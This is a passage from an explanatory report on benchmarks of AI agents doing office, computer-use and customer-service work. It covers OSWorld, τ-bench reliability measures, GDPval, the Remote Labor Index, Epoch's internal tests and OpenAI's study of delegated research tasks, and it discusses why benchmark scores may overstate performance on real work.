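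The most disputed question is how well the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-based horizons by converting scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two figures. Conversion errors could account for part of the gap, but its direction is plausible because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's and seldom come with a program that can score the result.

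## What do benchmarks of office and computer work show?

Agents now complete most of the tasks in the leading benchmark of computer use. But when the research organisation Epoch AI tried the best models of November 2026 on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Part of the difference comes from the two tests' different definitions of success.

### Scoring work without a test suite

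A script can check the results of some office tasks. If a user asks an agent to save a file in a certain folder or refund an order, the script can check the folder or the order database afterwards. Like a test suite, it can pass a wrong result if the mistake is somewhere it doesn't check.

There is no single correct way to write a report or make a design, so people usually judge the result, sometimes with help from a model. They may check it against each item in a rubric, a list of requirements such as "states the total cost". They may compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, or decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

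These methods can give very different scores to the same work. An agent whose reports each meet 19 of 20 requirements gets a rubric score of 95%, but if every requirement is essential, a client would reject all the reports. Experts might still prefer some of them to human reports with worse faults.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld, released in 2024, tests agents in ordinary desktop programs. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, and replies with an action such as clicking or typing. It then gets a new screenshot.

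Suppose a folder contains images of three receipts, and the user wants them added to a spreadsheet of expenses.

1. The agent opens each image and reads the date and the amount.
2. It opens the spreadsheet and finds the first empty row.
3. It types in the three entries.
4. It saves the file under the same name.

A script then opens the saved file and compares the cells with the expected values. An agent fails the task if it enters everything correctly but forgets to save, or if it reads £18.60 as £13.60. Neither mistake produces an error message, so the agent will notice it only by rechecking its work.

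The news site Claw Times, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, says agents completed about one in eight OSWorld tasks in 2024 and about two in three in 2026. TinyFish, a company blog, describes the tasks as ones a person would handle routinely, but it also gives a human baseline of 72%, which means people failed more than a quarter of them. Unclear instructions or overly strict grading scripts may explain some failures by both people and agents.

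The newer OSWorld 2.0 has a different set of tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. The human baseline comes from the original OSWorld, so Astra's nearly identical score doesn't show that it matches humans on the new tasks. Astra may have taken less time because it planned better and needed fewer steps, or because it produced each step faster.

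### Serving a customer under a policy

In τ-bench, also from 2024, the agent works for a shop or an airline, with a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer and gradually reveals what the customer wants. At the end, a scoring program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required.

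The shop's policy lets the agent change the items in a pending order only once. Suppose a customer asks to exchange a keyboard for a quieter model, and plans to ask about a mouse afterwards. An agent that exchanges the keyboard straight away can no longer change the mouse. A better agent first asks whether the customer wants any other changes, then makes both changes in one call. The first agent's tool calls all succeed, so it gets no warning that it acted too early.

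An agent can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the agent should often leave the database unchanged, and an agent that never understood the request would do the same.

A successor, τ²-bench, gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. An agent for a telephone company may have to talk the customer through restarting a phone. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 solved about 97% of these telephone tasks, leaving newer models little room to improve on them.

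Recent benchmarks require agents to follow rules during much longer tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days under an organisation's rules, without constant direction. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%), while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. The difference between the top two could be due to chance, but their lead over the 13 weakest models is too large for that. Each day contains many chances to break a rule, so a model could handle most requests correctly and still complete few days.

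### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 80% of them has a 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. It would have to succeed on 91.7% of attempts to have a 50% chance of eight straight successes, and on 98.7% to have a 90% chance.

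τ-bench uses a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. With eight successes in ten attempts and *k* = 2, this is 28/45, or about 62%.

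The similarly named pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It is a poor measure for tasks such as issuing refunds, because a failed attempt may pay the wrong customer before a later one succeeds.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks. All three agents in the table succeed on 80% of single attempts.

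| Chance of success on each task | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 51% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o solved about 61% of its retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% in all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% (0.61<sup>8</sup>) of them every time. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, much as METR later found with software tasks. This pattern is easier to work with than equal unreliability on every task, because a company can learn which requests to give the agent and send the others to a person.

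### Finished professional work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test whether models can produce the documents and designs that professionals deliver. In one task, a manufacturer tests mining vehicles by winding a large spool of cable in and out, which takes two workers. The language model has to design a stand that lets one worker do this safely, and submit a 3D model and a presentation. Experts in the occupation then compare the result with a human professional's, without knowing who made which.

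When the benchmark was released, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as the human's or better in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. The tasks come with complete instructions and specify the deliverable, so this result does not mean that the model could do 71% of a professional's job.

The Remote Labor Index (October 2025) is a much harsher test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and counts a project as automated only if the agent's work would satisfy a client as well as the freelancer's did. In early results, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects (six) and GPT-5 automated 1.7% (four), according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The commenter offers these figures as a counterpart to tests of current models, but they are a year old.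 They are still useful for comparison with GDPval's, which come from the same autumn. Many of the freelance projects require video, 3D graphics or other specialised design work, and a client who needs a finished product can't use one that is only mostly done.

The choice of occupations also affects the score. GDPval picked its occupations partly by their contribution to the economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, although Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering. Their selection of fields makes sense for comparing the most expensive models, but it can't show how much ordinary office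 work an agent could take over.

Epoch AI tested six models on a narrower but very realistic set of tasks drawn from its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used rubrics based on what Epoch expects of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

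Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failing result, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee. The score could also overstate how close the models are to automation, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

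### Bad plans, misread results and missing checks

According to the same reader's comment, 45.6% of failures on the Remote Labor Index were work below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed deliverables. These categories describe what was wrong with the product, not what caused it. A video may stop halfway because the agent planned badly and ran out of time, or because it misread an error message from the rendering program. In either case, the agent would have found the fault by watching the video before sending it.

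One of Epoch's examples shows how the causes combine. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. This planning mistake was recoverable, but Astra then misread the empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. Reading a few of them before writing the report might have shown that the models had run out of tokens. Someone who had to assign this failure a single cause could reasonably choose the bad plan, the misreading, or the failure to check.

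The evidence does not reliably show what share of failures in office work each cause accounts for. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced more than half of their failed multi-agent runs to a plan or policy, but a model assigned those labels, and the systems were not specifically office agents.

Other failures involve judgement, and a final check would not necessarily catch them. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart with far too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Fable could have confirmed every number and still missed the problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the next version's weaknesses are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. That is one experienced user's impression, and the token limit error in Epoch's experiment was fairly simple and came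 from a rival model released only weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's study of delegated research tasks

Benchmark designers choose their tasks and usually prefer ones they can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, instead examined work that the company's researchers had given to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how many tasks the agents completed without human intervention.

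| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied even more by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code to run trained models and serve them to users.

The estimates depend on automated judgements. In the method OpenAI described in a September report, an "agentic classifier", a model that can investigate a case before labelling it, determined whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November figures, so some details may have changed.

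Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly affect the reported success rate. If 32 of 100 delegated tasks clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 32/70, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. The classifier may also wrongly accept work that contains a hidden fault.

A task can succeed even if a researcher has to intervene. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention over the previous six months. Yet the summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026) on the study uses the 25% figure to claim that agents fail 75% of such coding tasks. Some of that 75% may be tasks that succeeded after one correction from a researcher.

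Changes in what people delegate make the trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improve. If monitoring makes up 10% of the delegated work, the overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 40%, the rate rises to 47%. Conversely, researchers who trust a better agent may give it harder tasks, which lowers its success rate and hides the improvement. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

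Selection may also explain why success declines so little with task length. Researchers may hand over a whole day's work only when they expect the agent to manage it. If agents had a constant risk of failure per minute, as in Ord's half-life model, a 46% success rate on one group of tasks would imply 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's estimate is 35%.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that agents can be very useful to experts who supervise them, even when they fail more than half of the longer tasks on their own.

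### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Naam thinks OpenAI's data is evidence that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are wrong, because they extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which are based on clear-cut tasks. Naam calculates that extending METR's trend gives the best model of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. (The ratio of 33 mentioned earlier compares matching models rather than using the best one available.) Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

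In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal basis for estimating time horizons. The second is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead. The third, about impossible tasks, seems the most serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or can't be done with the access the agent has.

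Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly reduce an 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example of METR's method had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to about 5 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. The fivefold reduction in the 15% case would explain a good part of Naam's ratio of 33, but not all.

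The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears to be. OpenAI's estimates allow a rough calculation of the horizon at two different rates. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups, a logistic curve through the estimates gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
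| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not drastically slower than the 3.6 months METR reports. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and its October value is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. So Naam can be right that agents remain unreliable on short tasks while their success on long ones rises quickly. The calculation is crude because two points determine each curve and the 80% horizons lie far outside the data. Changes in delegation also affect the result.

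METR does not present its benchmark as a measure of all work, and Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A separate METR assessment, summarised by The Rundown AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, agents are already useful in at least one company's real work. But METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

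Epoch's latest test supports Naam's view of current ability. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the employee standard. The result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. By October, Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now leave part of that work to AI.
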